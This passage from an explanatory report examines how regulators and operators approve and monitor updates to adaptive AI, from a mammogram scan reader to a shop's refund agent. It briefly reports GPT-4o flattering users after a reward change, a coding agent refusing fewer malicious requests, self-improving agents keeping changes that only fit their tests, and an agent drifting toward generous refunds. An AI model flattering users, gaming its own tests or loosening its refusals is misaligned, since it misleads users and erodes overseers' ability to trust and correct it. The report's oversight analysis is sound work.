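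This is a weakness in the rule, because statistical significance measures how strong the evidence of a difference is, not how much the difference matters. A maker with a small test set could call a change minor even if it lowered sensitivity by three percentage points. The losses from several such changes could add up, a problem called bio-creep. A regulator can reduce this weakness by specifying the test set and its minimum size. The NMPA already has suitable test sets, its certified "assessment datasets". Independent laboratories use them to test products, and makers cannot see them. Using one is optional, though Liu and Yu say it counts strongly in a product's favour.

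The Chinese approach is fairly easy to follow, and it has the advantage that makers cannot avoid review merely by predicting a change. But Liu and Yu acknowledge that the paperwork is heavy, especially for start-ups, and that some developers leave out features that would trigger costly requirements. The approach also has no route to approval for systems that learn in use.

### The European Union: substantial modification

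Two EU laws apply to an AI system that reads medical scans. The Medical Devices Regulation covers devices of every kind, and the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include most medical AI that needs an outside assessment. Afdideh and colleagues stress that the AI Act does not replace the device law, so makers must satisfy both.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs another after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

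Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The 2021 draft of the Act already contained this idea, and Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues complained at the time that the draft did not explain what such a description should contain. The complaint still holds. In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues found that "substantial modification" was still ambiguous and that the EU had no equivalent of the FDA's plan, though EU bodies had begun to issue joint guidance.

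The Act's monitoring duty, in Article 72, partly makes up for the exemption. Developers of high-risk systems must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and check that the system still meets the requirements. Medical device makers can combine this with the monitoring that device law already requires. If a system learns, its developers would discover through this monitoring that a planned change had an unintended result. Article 15 also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

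These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU has already moved the dates once, so developers should check them before planning around them.

So if the maker wants to release version 2 today, it only needs to consider device law. It has to ask its notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, to approve changes that could affect safety or performance. Version 2 is designed to change performance, so it will probably need approval. From August 2028, the maker could avoid a new assessment under the AI Act by describing the retraining in its documentation. It would still need approval under device law, so this option is much less useful to the maker than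 a plan that the FDA has accepted.

The device law gives makers little guidance. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of guidance on continuous validation of adaptive algorithms among the problems with current device rules. In 2020 a European trade association for device makers concluded that learning devices could comply with the law, but also asked for practical guidance.

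The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. Its definition of an AI system fits them well enough, since it covers varying degrees of autonomy and the possibility of adapting after release. The strict duties depend on what the agent is for, so an agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk. The online shop's refund agent probably would not be, and there would then be no conformity assessment to repeat.

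Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on past hiring decisions, and the developer has documented this. The developer foresaw that the agent would write notes, but not what they would contain. If foreseeing the memory were enough, every later change in the agent's behaviour would count as planned, and the exemption would cover almost anything. A stricter reading, on which the developer must also set limits on the results, is more plausible because Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system "and its performance". A drop in refusals like the one Shao and colleagues measured in their coding agent is unlikely to fall within any limits a developer had written down.

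### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The UK is rewriting its rules. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a National Commission in September 2025, which reported on 10 September 2026. The commission's central conclusion, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), is that regulation must become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". "Lifecycle-based" means assessing and monitoring a device for as long as it is in use, and relying less on a single assessment at the start.

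HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission recommended that the MHRA create clear ways to manage and authorise changes in advance. The commission reasoned that AI models need regular upkeep to stay safe, and that the current framework "does not enable this best practice easily". It also expected that identifying and checking every change before a product goes on sale would become impractical as devices grow more adaptive.

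Other recommendations cover the period after release. Makers would report on performance more regularly and could face fines for breaking the rules. Contracts between makers and hospitals would specify who controls each risk. Under a staged authorisation, a promising product could first go to hospitals that are well prepared to use AI, with additional controls, while the maker gathers the evidence for full authorisation.

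The commission also found that makers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest risk class. A rule about when to repeat an outside examination cannot apply to a product that never had one. The commission therefore wanted better classification and suggested that some of these products may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes, and to consult on classification in 2027. The MHRA is also starting a third phase of its AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators try out methods together. This phase will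 cover methods for monitoring devices after release. Accepting the recommendations does not by itself change the law, and for now the maker of the scan reader has no settled British route to get version 2 authorised in advance.

The guidance may well resemble the FDA's. In March 2026, the MHRA gave a presentation on change control plans to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The definition in the commission's *Summary minutes* (2026) has the same three elements as the FDA's: planned changes, methods for controlling them and an assessment of their impact. But commissioners wanted to consider how to build monitoring into the plans. They also asked which performance data regulators would see, and whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology.

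South Korea has a separate statute for digital medical products, the Digital Medical Products Act, in force since January 2025. The other countries mostly regulate AI under general device law, supplemented by guidance, which a regulator can revise faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

### Variations on the update

Small differences in the update can change the answer. The table leaves out the UK because its new guidance is still in preparation.

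| Change to the scan reader | United States | China | EU device law | EU AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the new hospital's scans, described in advance | Release after passing the plan's tests | New submission if performance differs significantly | Probably needs approval | No new assessment |
| The same retraining, not described in advance | Probably a new submission | New submission if performance differs significantly | Probably needs approval | New assessment if it affects compliance |
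| A new network design | Probably a new submission, unless the plan covers it | Normally a new submission | Probably needs approval | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance |
| Automatic learning every night | Possible in principle under a plan | Not allowed | Little specific guidance | No new assessment within limits fixed in advance |

Describing the retraining in advance helps the maker a great deal in the United States but not at all in China, so a company that sells in both countries may have version 2 in American hospitals while its Chinese customers still use version 1. It then has to monitor both versions and keep their results separate.

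### Changes that nobody foresaw

One objection to change control plans is that they cover only the changes someone thought of, while the most dangerous ones may be those nobody expected. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues accept that the plans cover only foreseen changes. Any change beyond the agreed limits has to go through the normal review.

Approving a plan for future changes is reasonable for updates that a developer chooses to make. A developer who wants to make a change outside the plan knows this in advance and can apply for approval. The plan therefore saves time on routine updates without weakening the review of unusual ones.

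But some changes happen without such a decision. A supplier may replace the language model inside an agent, or the agent may save a procedure that leads it to approve more refunds. People may not realise there is anything to submit. The overseer of such a system therefore needs limits on its behaviour that apply whatever the cause, as well as a list of permitted changes.

A change listed in a plan can also have unexpected effects. OpenAI's addition of user votes to GPT-4o's rewards was a routine change that a plan might well have listed, and the resulting version, which flattered users, could have passed a protocol based on the company's usual tests. An overseer who accepts a plan should therefore be able to suspend it when monitoring finds a problem the tests missed. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues supported the FDA's approach on the similar condition that the regulator be sufficiently involved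 in overseeing data from real use.

Developers also have a reason to write plans broadly. A plan to "retrain to improve performance" would cover almost any update, and the regulator would have approved very little. The FDA prevents this by insisting on specific changes, but a specific plan goes out of date sooner. A plan for a whole category of technology, as the commissioners suggested, would cover more changes, but its tests would be less likely to suit each product.

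Even a specific plan leaves the hardest choices to the maker. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither the American nor the European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or what thresholds are acceptable. They built the AEGIS monitoring system to help fill that gap.

### Reviews that delay a better version

The opposite objection is that frequent reapproval freezes systems and delays repairs. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues write that a full reassessment generally takes many months. If the new hospital sees 12 cancers a month, version 2 would catch 10 percentage points more of them, or 1.2 a month. About seven cancers would therefore be missed during a six-month review, unless radiologists found them unaided.

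Releasing version 2 without review has a cost as well. Suppose 100 other hospitals of the same size use the reader, and there is a 5% chance that version 2 is three percentage points worse there in some way the tests did not reveal. On average, that would add

0.05 × 100 × 12 × 0.03 = 1.8 missed cancers a month

which is more than the 1.2 gained at the new hospital. If version 2 is better at the other hospitals too, as the original test set suggests, the balance could easily tip the other way. But the maker does not have to treat all the hospitals alike. It could release version 2 at the new hospital, where the benefit is large and well supported, and keep version 1 elsewhere until it has more evidence. The price is the work of maintaining two versions. An overseer can encourage this by making approval quicker for an update with a limited release.

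Some evidence suggests that leaving a model unchanged can be harmful. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers built it on data from 2013 to 2015, and an outside evaluation found that it identified sepsis poorly. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues argue that periodic updates based on monitoring would have made such a system much safer. However, the case does not show that approval rules kept the model from improving, and the model may have been weak from the start.

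It is similarly hard to tell how much regulation explains the scarcity of devices that learn in use, since makers may also worry about liability or find that a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Still, the objection is convincing for urgent repairs. For these, an overseer could adopt Salvador's rule that the developer only has to notify the regulator. This suits a narrow fix that the developer can easily reverse much better than a full retraining, which may repair one fault and introduce another.

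### A schedule of changes for the refund agent

Most agents have no regulator to decide which changes need approval, but an overseer can borrow from all of these rules. For the shop's refund agent, the schedule might look like this:

| Change or event | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|
| Lowering the refund limit, removing a tool or switching the agent off | Act at once and tell the overseer afterwards |
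| Rewording the standing instructions | Pass the agreed tests before release |
| A new version of the supplier's language model | Pass the agreed tests before switching, or straight away if the supplier switched without notice |
| A new saved procedure that mentions refunds | Have a member of staff read it before the agent can use it |
| Raising the £100 limit, adding a tool that can move money, or turning on further training | Get a new approval |
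| Refunds rise above 8% of orders, whatever the cause | Send all refunds to a person until the shop has found the reason |

The shop can restrict the agent without a new approval because waiting for one could only prolong harm. A change needs a new approval if it increases what the agent can do or makes its later behaviour harder to predict. The tests for the middle rows should include demands for unreasonable refunds. The shop should set the number of test cases in advance so that nobody can make a decline look insignificant by running fewer.

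The 8% limit is meant to catch changes that nobody submits for approval. If the agent has learned from five-star reviews to be generous with refunds, the shop may not know which note or procedure caused the change, or when it happened. But the shop can still see that refunds have risen from 5% of orders to 9%, and stop the agent from issuing more while someone reads the notes.

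## Test each update so that small losses do not add up

The tests in the shop's schedule, like those in a change control plan, compare a new version with an old one. The product can get steadily worse even if every comparison is sound. One cause is a test that allows a small loss each time. Another is repetition, since a developer who runs enough tests will approve some bad updates by chance.

### A test that forgives small losses

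Suppose the regulator judges the scan reader on its sensitivity and specificity. Requiring every update to improve both would block many useful ones, because a program that catches more cancers often raises a few more false alarms. The regulator can instead set a non-inferiority margin, *ε*, which is the largest loss the test will accept. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, built their rule on this idea. An update from version *f* to version *f*′ is acceptable if

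*m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − *ε*ₖ for every measure *k*, and *m*ₖ(*f*′) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one

where *m*ₖ is the true value of a measure such as sensitivity. Nobody knows the true values, so the maker has to demonstrate both conditions with data. The test starts from the assumption that the update is unacceptable. A small test set therefore counts against the maker, whereas under the Chinese rule it can make a decline look insignificant.

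On the original 200 test cancers, version 2 of the scan reader caught 14 that version 1 missed, and missed 8 that version 1 caught. The gain is 3 percentage points and its standard error is about 2.3 points, so the lower 95% limit is

0.03 − 1.645 × 0.0234 ≈ −0.008

The maker has shown that sensitivity is not worse by more than the 0.05 margin, but not that it is better. The false alarm rate is unchanged, so the update fails. With 2,000 cancers and the same proportions, the lower limit would be about +0.018 and the update would pass, provided specificity also stayed within its margin. The maker could also treat sensitivity at the new hospital as a separate measure, since the rule allows measures for subgroups. The gain there was 10 points on 100 cancers, which is clear enough to count as an improvement. But the maker has to name that measure before seeing the results, or it could search through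 subgroups until one looked better.

Now suppose version 1 has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90%, and each later version loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, alternately. Compared with the version before it, every update is acceptable, because the loss is half the margin and the other measure really does improve. After 20 updates, each measure has fallen ten times and risen ten times:

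10 × (−0.025) + 10 × 0.0125 = −0.125

Sensitivity is now 73.5% and specificity 77.5%. The reader marks 147 of 200 cancers instead of 172 and raises more than twice as many false alarms, although every test result was correct. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep and have seen it in trials that compared each new drug with the latest one to pass the same kind of trial. Feng and colleagues expect it to be a bigger problem for software, which makers can change quickly and cheaply. A maker acting in good faith could still cause it by simplifying its model several times to cut costs and losing a little accuracy each time.

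### Twenty tests at the 5% level

A test at the 5% level accepts an unacceptable update at most 5% of the time. If a maker submits 20 updates that just fail the standard, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Running each test at 0.25% instead would bring this down to about 5%. But stricter tests also reject more good updates unless the maker collects more data, and the maker would have to know in advance how many updates it was going to propose.

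The two problems make each other worse. If the maker compares each update only with the last version, a bad update that passes the test by luck becomes the standard for the next one.

### Six policies for approving updates

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies, with a margin of 0.05 on both sensitivity and specificity. Two need no test, because one accepts every update and the other never changes the product. Two others run the acceptability test at the 5% level, one against the last approved version and the other against the first. The last two require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and they limit the tests with an error budget.

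In the "slow decline" simulation, the maker's proposals followed the alternating pattern above. In "ups and downs", the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In "more data", the maker kept retraining one model on a growing dataset. In "large gains", each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The table gives sensitivity either at the end of the run or averaged over it. For bad approvals, it gives the highest average number in any 15-step window.

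| Policy | Slow decline, final | Bad approvals | Ups and downs, final | Bad approvals | More data, average | Large gains, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Useless | Not reported | 0.711 | 15.0 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the last version | 0.715 | 1.18 | 0.801 | 0.02 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.06 | 0.749 | 6.3 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
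| Error budget that refills with time | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Error budget that also grows with improvements | 0.777 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 | 0.825 | 0.757 |
| Never change | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0 | 0.574 | 0.682 |

Comparing each new version with the previous one allowed bio-creep in the slow decline, where specificity also fell, from 0.79 to 0.72. The same policy did best in the ups and downs. Comparing with the first version went wrong there, because once the product had improved a great deal, a new version could lose most of the improvement and still beat the original. A fixed performance target, like the one for the Fibresolve update, has the same weakness, though it does set a floor.

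The error budgets prevented nearly all bad approvals, but they delayed good updates. When every proposal was a large gain, average sensitivity was about 0.755 with a budget and 0.771 when each update was compared with the last version. That loss is small enough for a regulator to accept, since it cannot know beforehand whether a maker's updates will be good. Never changing the product was the worst policy in three of the four simulations. The simulations were idealised, with 50 runs each, an unchanging population and a correct answer for every case, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the exact figures.

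### How a maker spends and earns back the error budget

The first budget works like this:

1. The regulator sets a budget for the expected number of bad approvals in a window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. In the simulations the budget was 0.2 per 15 steps, which also keeps the chance of even one bad approval in a window to at most 20%.
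2. When the maker proposes an update, it spends part of the budget, say 0.05, which becomes the error level for testing that update. It spends this amount whether or not the update passes.
3. The maker compares the update with the approved versions from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Because a failure ends the sequence, each comparison can use the full 0.05.
4. After four such proposals the budget is empty. The maker can't test another update until the first set of tests drops out of the window and its 0.05 returns.

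If the window never ends, the maker never regains any of the budget it has used, and the tests eventually become so strict that good updates fail too. With a limited window, bad approvals can still add up, since a budget of 0.2 per 15 steps allows an average of two over 150 steps. Feng and colleagues concede that no automatic policy they studied offers both permanent control of bad approvals and quick approval of good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

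Under the other budget, a maker can also increase it by improving the product. A version that is better than the last benchmark on every measure, with no margin, becomes the new benchmark, and each new benchmark in the window adds another 0.2 to the budget. If every approval added to the budget, a maker could increase it without making any progress by switching back and forth between two versions that were each within the other's margin.

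### When the patients change too

All of this assumes that a version that is better today will still be better next year. Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which the ranking of the versions kept changing. The policy with the time-based budget approved versions that looked better only when they were tested, and it ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the model that never changed. Averaged over the run, the gap was smaller, 0.69 against 0.71.

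Leaving a model unchanged also carries risks. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care and ran it without updates on ten years of hospital records. Its average loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The average error of another model, which predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews, rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars.

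Feng's answer is to run several approval policies side by side and give more weight to those that have done well recently. After each batch of cases with known answers, every policy's weight changes in proportion to

old weight × exp(−*λ* × loss)

where *λ* sets how fast the weights move. With *λ* = 1.6, two policies that start level and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 end the round with 58% and 42% of the weight. The system can also abstain at a fixed cost *δ*, for example by sending a scan to a radiologist without a score. As long as the population does not shift too abruptly, Feng can then choose settings that keep the expected average loss below *δ* plus a margin. This makes it fairly safe to include even a reckless policy such as accepting everything, because a policy that performs badly loses its weight.

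Feng simulated four settings, including one where the population shifted just after each approval and one where it was stable but most updates were harmful. The best single policy varied by setting, but a mixture of 12 policies did about as well as the best one, or better, in all four. On the intensive care data, accepting every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and the mixture's loss was about 0.08.

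The guarantee is loose because the margin in these simulations was 0.6*δ*, which allows an average loss up to 60% above the loss from abstaining. The method also needs correct answers soon after each prediction. Hospitals soon learn whether an intensive care patient has died, but the maker of the scan reader would learn about missed cancers too late to keep the weights up to date.

### Reusing the same test cases

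Mammograms with confirmed diagnoses are expensive, so a maker will want to test version 3 on the same cases as version 2. But the maker learns something about those cases from each result, and after enough rounds the updates may fit the quirks of the test set instead of improving the product.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated 50 updates to a model, all tested on the same 100 test cases. The initial model was already the best possible, so every update made it worse. The simulated developer learned only whether each update had passed, but used those results to look for changes that suited the test set. When each update was given an ordinary test at the 10% level, at least one worse model passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the model's AUC (the chance that it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient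 without it) appeared on the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. This developer was trying to overfit, so 75% is closer to a worst case than to normal practice.

Telling the developer only "approved" or "denied" limits what it can learn, but the simulation shows that this is not enough without a stricter test. Each new update can depend on all the earlier answers, so 15 rounds of yes or no can lead to 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 different tests. Dividing the permitted error equally among all of them is safe but very strict. Feng and colleagues therefore let an update that passes hand its share of the permitted error to the tests that follow. They also take into account that successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

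In a simulation with mostly good updates, 15 rounds and 800 test cases, equal division approved an average of two updates, recycling approved 4.5, and the best method approved 5.5. The best method also reached an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. It requires developers to write down in advance exactly how they would retrain the model if they ignored the test results. Developers with a change control plan have already written much of this.

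### Agents that test their own updates

An agent that rewrites its own instructions may propose hundreds of changes and keep each one that raises its score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) ran small language models this way on 40 maths problems. When no real improvement was available, the agents still kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes did not help on fresh problems. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

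ZayxShawn's remedy treats the test as a series of bets. The new version starts with a stake of 1, which is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new version solves a problem and by 0.5 when only the old one does. Problems that both or neither solve don't count. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins (1.5^8 ≈ 25.6). If the new version is no better, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the agent stops testing.

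That limit applies to each change separately, so errors can still build up over a long run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of even one useless or harmful change over the whole run to *δ*. Test number *k* may use an error level of *δ* / (*k*(*k* + 1)), and these levels never add up to more than *δ*. With *δ* = 0.05, the level is 0.025 for the first test and 0.00045 for the tenth. Stricter levels also make real improvements easier to miss. In one of the paper's calculations, the chance of detecting a real gain of fixed size fell from 28.7% at the 5% level to 4.6% at the tenth test's level.

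ZayxShawn thinks such corrections are too cautious, after seeing one miss the only real improvement in some runs. *Statistical Gödel Machines* partly supports this view. In its synthetic trials, limiting errors over the whole run mostly blocked changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones, and the systems ended up performing worse than with a separate limit for each change. A whole-run limit is therefore hard to justify where a useless change does no damage, but it makes more sense where a single bad update could do serious harm.

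In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (November 2026), Gao, Qi and Cui propose a method to limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse. They tested it on six combinations of task and model over 30 rounds. When they kept every update that scored higher, 45.59% of accepted updates were not real improvements, compared with 2.78% under their method. Two methods that limited errors over the whole run accepted almost no updates.

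Yet the careless rule ended with an average gain of 23.6 points, compared with 24.8 for the new method, and it did better in two of the six combinations. Most of its bad updates must have done little harm or been made up for later. Its performance was much less steady, though. Its worst drop during a run averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for the new method.

The method of Gao and colleagues also allows bio-creep. It accepts losses of up to 0.10 and measures them only against the previous version. Five updates that each lost 0.09 would lower the score by 0.45, and none would count as an error. Nothing like this happened in the experiments, but the guarantee does not rule it out. Comparing each update with all earlier versions, as the 2019 error budgets do, would fix this.

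*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for how an agent's change can alter the cases it later receives. According to the paper, nobody has proved the whole combination safe.

### Models with no single measure of accuracy

A scan reader has two main measures, but the developer of a general-purpose model may track a hundred. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one on all of them, the tests are independent, and each non-inferiority test has a 95% chance of passing such a version. The chance of passing all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so requiring a pass on every measure would block almost every harmless update. Requiring an improvement on at least one measure would block almost nothing, because if the developer tests for improvement at the 5% level, the chance that at least one measure appears to have improved is 99.4%.

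The developer can avoid this by choosing a short list of measures on which a loss would matter, and by naming in advance the one the update is meant to improve. Tests based on the list will not catch changes in behaviour that it leaves out, just as OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o left out flattery.

The margin should also depend on how rare the failure is. A loss of 5 percentage points is modest for a sensitivity of 86%. But the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused 99.4% of malicious requests at first, and a 5-point margin would let that fall to 94.4%. The share of requests it failed to refuse would rise from 0.6% to 5.6%, more than nine times as many. For rare failures, the margin is better set on the failure rate itself, for example by letting it rise by no more than a quarter. The developer will then need far more test cases.

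Updates to agents can also interact. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of updates to an agent's instructions, memory, skills and tools that were each safe alone. In a simulated bank, 22 of 157 pairs were unsafe, as were 19 of 1,243 on a broader benchmark. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group with access to certain bank accounts, and another adds a new account to those the group can access. Each is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account. Testing each update on top of the current version would cover both changes, but it would reveal the problem only if a test case used them together.

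Much of the medical approach still works for the online shop's refund agent. The shop could write 200 emails that demand unreasonable refunds and require each update's refusal rate to be no more than 3 percentage points below that of the best version so far. This limits the total loss to about 3 points, however many updates there are. With 200 emails, the margin can't be much smaller. If an equally good version differs from the best one on eight emails, four in each direction, the lower 95% limit on the difference in refusal rates is −2.3 points, so the update passes. With 100 emails and the same proportions, the limit would be −3.3 points and the update would fail.

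The shop should log every attempt, including failures, and write new emails after every ten or so attempts. It then has to run the best earlier version on the new emails too, which may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model behind it. Before that happens, the shop should run that version on a reserve of unused emails and store the answers.

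## Monitor the system in use and respond to what is found

An update that passes every test will still encounter cases in use that the tests did not cover. An overseer therefore needs signals to watch, outcomes to compare them with, thresholds that trigger an investigation, and a response that somebody is ready to carry out. The EU will require a monitoring plan for high-risk systems, but monitoring that satisfies the law can still detect a serious decline in performance too late.

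### Three problems to look for

Gerke and colleagues want regulators to watch for covariate shift, concept drift and instability, which they had discussed in their 2019 article on regulatory lockdown.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. Suppose the scan reader marks 90% of cancers in ordinary breast tissue but only 70% in dense tissue, which hides tumours. If 20% of a hospital's cancers are in dense tissue, overall sensitivity is 86%. If the hospital begins to see more young women, whose tissue tends to be denser, that share might rise to 45%. Overall sensitivity would then fall to 81%, even though the reader would be as good as before on each kind of tissue.

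Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In March, the online shop's refund agent is right to refuse a customer who returns shoes after 40 days. In April, the shop extends its returns period to 60 days, and the agent should now grant the same request. The emails look no different, so a monitor that examines only inputs will miss the change.

A model is unstable if small, irrelevant differences in the input cause large differences in the output. If the reader scores a scan at 0.45 but scores the same scan at 0.60 when it is shifted by one pixel, two practically identical patients may get different care.

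Detecting each of these problems requires different data. An overseer can check for covariate shift within days using inputs alone, and can test for instability at any time by running the system on slightly altered copies of old cases. Concept drift is harder to detect because it usually shows up only when somebody learns the outcomes.

### The people around the model

Monitoring could cover all of this and still miss the cause of a decline, because the patient's outcome also depends on what people do with the output. Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should therefore assess the whole system of use. They expect medical AI to vary more than drugs do between testing and ordinary practice, because its effect depends on staffing, training and workflow.

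In the early 2000s, the US agency that runs Medicare gave doctors a financial incentive to read mammograms with computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of scan-reading software. A later study found that doctors performed no better with the software, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it.

They also question an example from the FDA's 2019 paper, in which a program monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen and warns of a coming crisis. After retraining, it gives the warning 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms. But staff who see a healthy-looking patient when the alarm sounds may begin to doubt the alarms and respond to fewer of them.

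Payment can matter too. A regulator might approve a program on the understanding that doctors can overrule it, but doctors will rarely do so if an insurer pays only for the treatment the program recommends.

If regulators followed this argument fully, they would approve a product for one hospital at a time, with named users. Britain's fertility regulator already licenses individual clinics for certain techniques in this way. Gerke and colleagues concede that device regulators cannot do the same, because they lack the staff, the political support and perhaps the legal authority. They also concede that it might hold back innovation. They suggest smaller steps, such as training for users, inspections and statistics on how treatment decisions change over time.

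A hospital can go further than a regulator because it can observe the scan reader in use. It might record how often each radiologist overrules the scan reader and how long they spend on each scan. If overrulings become less frequent, the scan reader may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking it. The hospital could find out which by adding a few old scans that the scan reader is known to get wrong, without telling the radiologists.

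### 12,600 patients for a five-point fall

Suppose the reader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. How many cancers must the hospital see before it can tell? If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, the standard formula gives

*n* = [ (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.90 − 0.85) ]² ≈ 252

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If 2% of patients have cancer, the hospital has to scan 252 / 0.02 = 12,600 people. At 600 scans a month, that takes 21 months, during which the reader misses about 13 cancers that it would have marked before.

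Detecting a fall in specificity from 90% to 85% takes the same number of cases, but these are healthy patients, who make up 98% of those scanned, so about 257 scans are enough, or less than two weeks' work. Monitoring will therefore tend to reveal extra false alarms long before it reveals missed cancers, which do more harm.

Large falls can be detected with fewer cases. If sensitivity dropped to 70%, about 20 cancers would be enough. Pooling data also helps, since 100 hospitals of this size see 1,200 cancers a month and could detect a general five-point fall in about a week. But a five-point fall at only one hospital would lower the pooled figure by a twentieth of a point. The maker therefore also needs to break the figures down by hospital and scanner type, although detecting a fall in these smaller groups will take longer.

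### Outcomes that arrive late or distorted

The calculation assumes that the hospital knows who had cancer. The hospital finds out quickly about the patients whose scans the reader marks, because they have biopsies. Other patients with cancer may not learn that they have it until they develop symptoms.

Counting only the missed cancers that come to light within a year makes the AI reader look better than it is. Suppose it marks 85 of 100 cancers, and 5 of the 15 it missed come to light within a year. The hospital's records then contain 90 cancers, of which the reader marked 85, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%. When its true sensitivity was 90%, the same method would have given about 96%, so a five-point fall appears as a fall of about two points.

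Radiologists can correct for this by rereading a random sample of unmarked scans, but the sample has to be large. With the figures above and a specificity of 90%, 1,000 unmarked scans would contain only three or four missed cancers.

Acting on a prediction can distort the record in the other direction. Suppose a program warns that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, and 60 of them would without treatment. Doctors respond with antibiotics and prevent 30 cases. The records show 30 cases of sepsis after 100 warnings, so half of the program's 60 correct warnings look like false alarms. The program appears less accurate as doctors prevent more cases. If the maker retrains it on these records, the new version may learn that patients with these warning signs usually stay well, and stop warning about them.

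The hospital can reduce this problem by recording what treatment followed each warning. It can also run a new version at first without showing staff its predictions, so that the predictions don't affect treatment and distort the outcomes. For a program already in use, withholding warnings about randomly chosen patients would give less distorted figures, but it would be hard to justify if the warnings help.

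### What adverse-event reports leave out

Regulators mostly rely on reports of individual cases in which something went wrong. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review, led by Babic, of the FDA's database of such reports. The review found 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, an average of just over one per device. The reviewers called the system "insufficient for properly assessing the safety and effectiveness" of these devices.

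Covariate shift and concept drift do not count as adverse events, so nobody can report them. If the scan reader's sensitivity slips from 90% to 85%, each additional missed cancer looks like the expected misses. The low number of reports is therefore poor evidence that drift is rare, though it does not show that drift is common. The reviewers wanted makers to publish quarterly updates on how their devices were performing.

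### Decisions and alarms in AEGIS

With AEGIS, Afdideh and colleagues try to turn such monitoring into rules that a computer can apply. In each round, the maker retrains the model on new data, and AEGIS assigns the new version one of four decisions: approval, conditional approval (release with closer monitoring), clinical review (experts check it first) or rejection. Separately, it raises an alarm if the version already in use appears to be at risk.

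Besides the training set, the maker keeps two other sets of data. The first is a fixed "golden" set, which the maker uses to test every new version and never uses for training. The second is data from each new batch of patients, which the maker first uses to test for drift and adds to the training set after experts have checked it.

AEGIS looks for drift by using a statistical test to check whether each measurement has the same distribution in the new batch as in older data. A trial on sepsis prediction used 34 measurements. The drift score runs from 0 to 1, and the published scores match the share of measurements that had shifted, such as 0.412 for 14 of 34.

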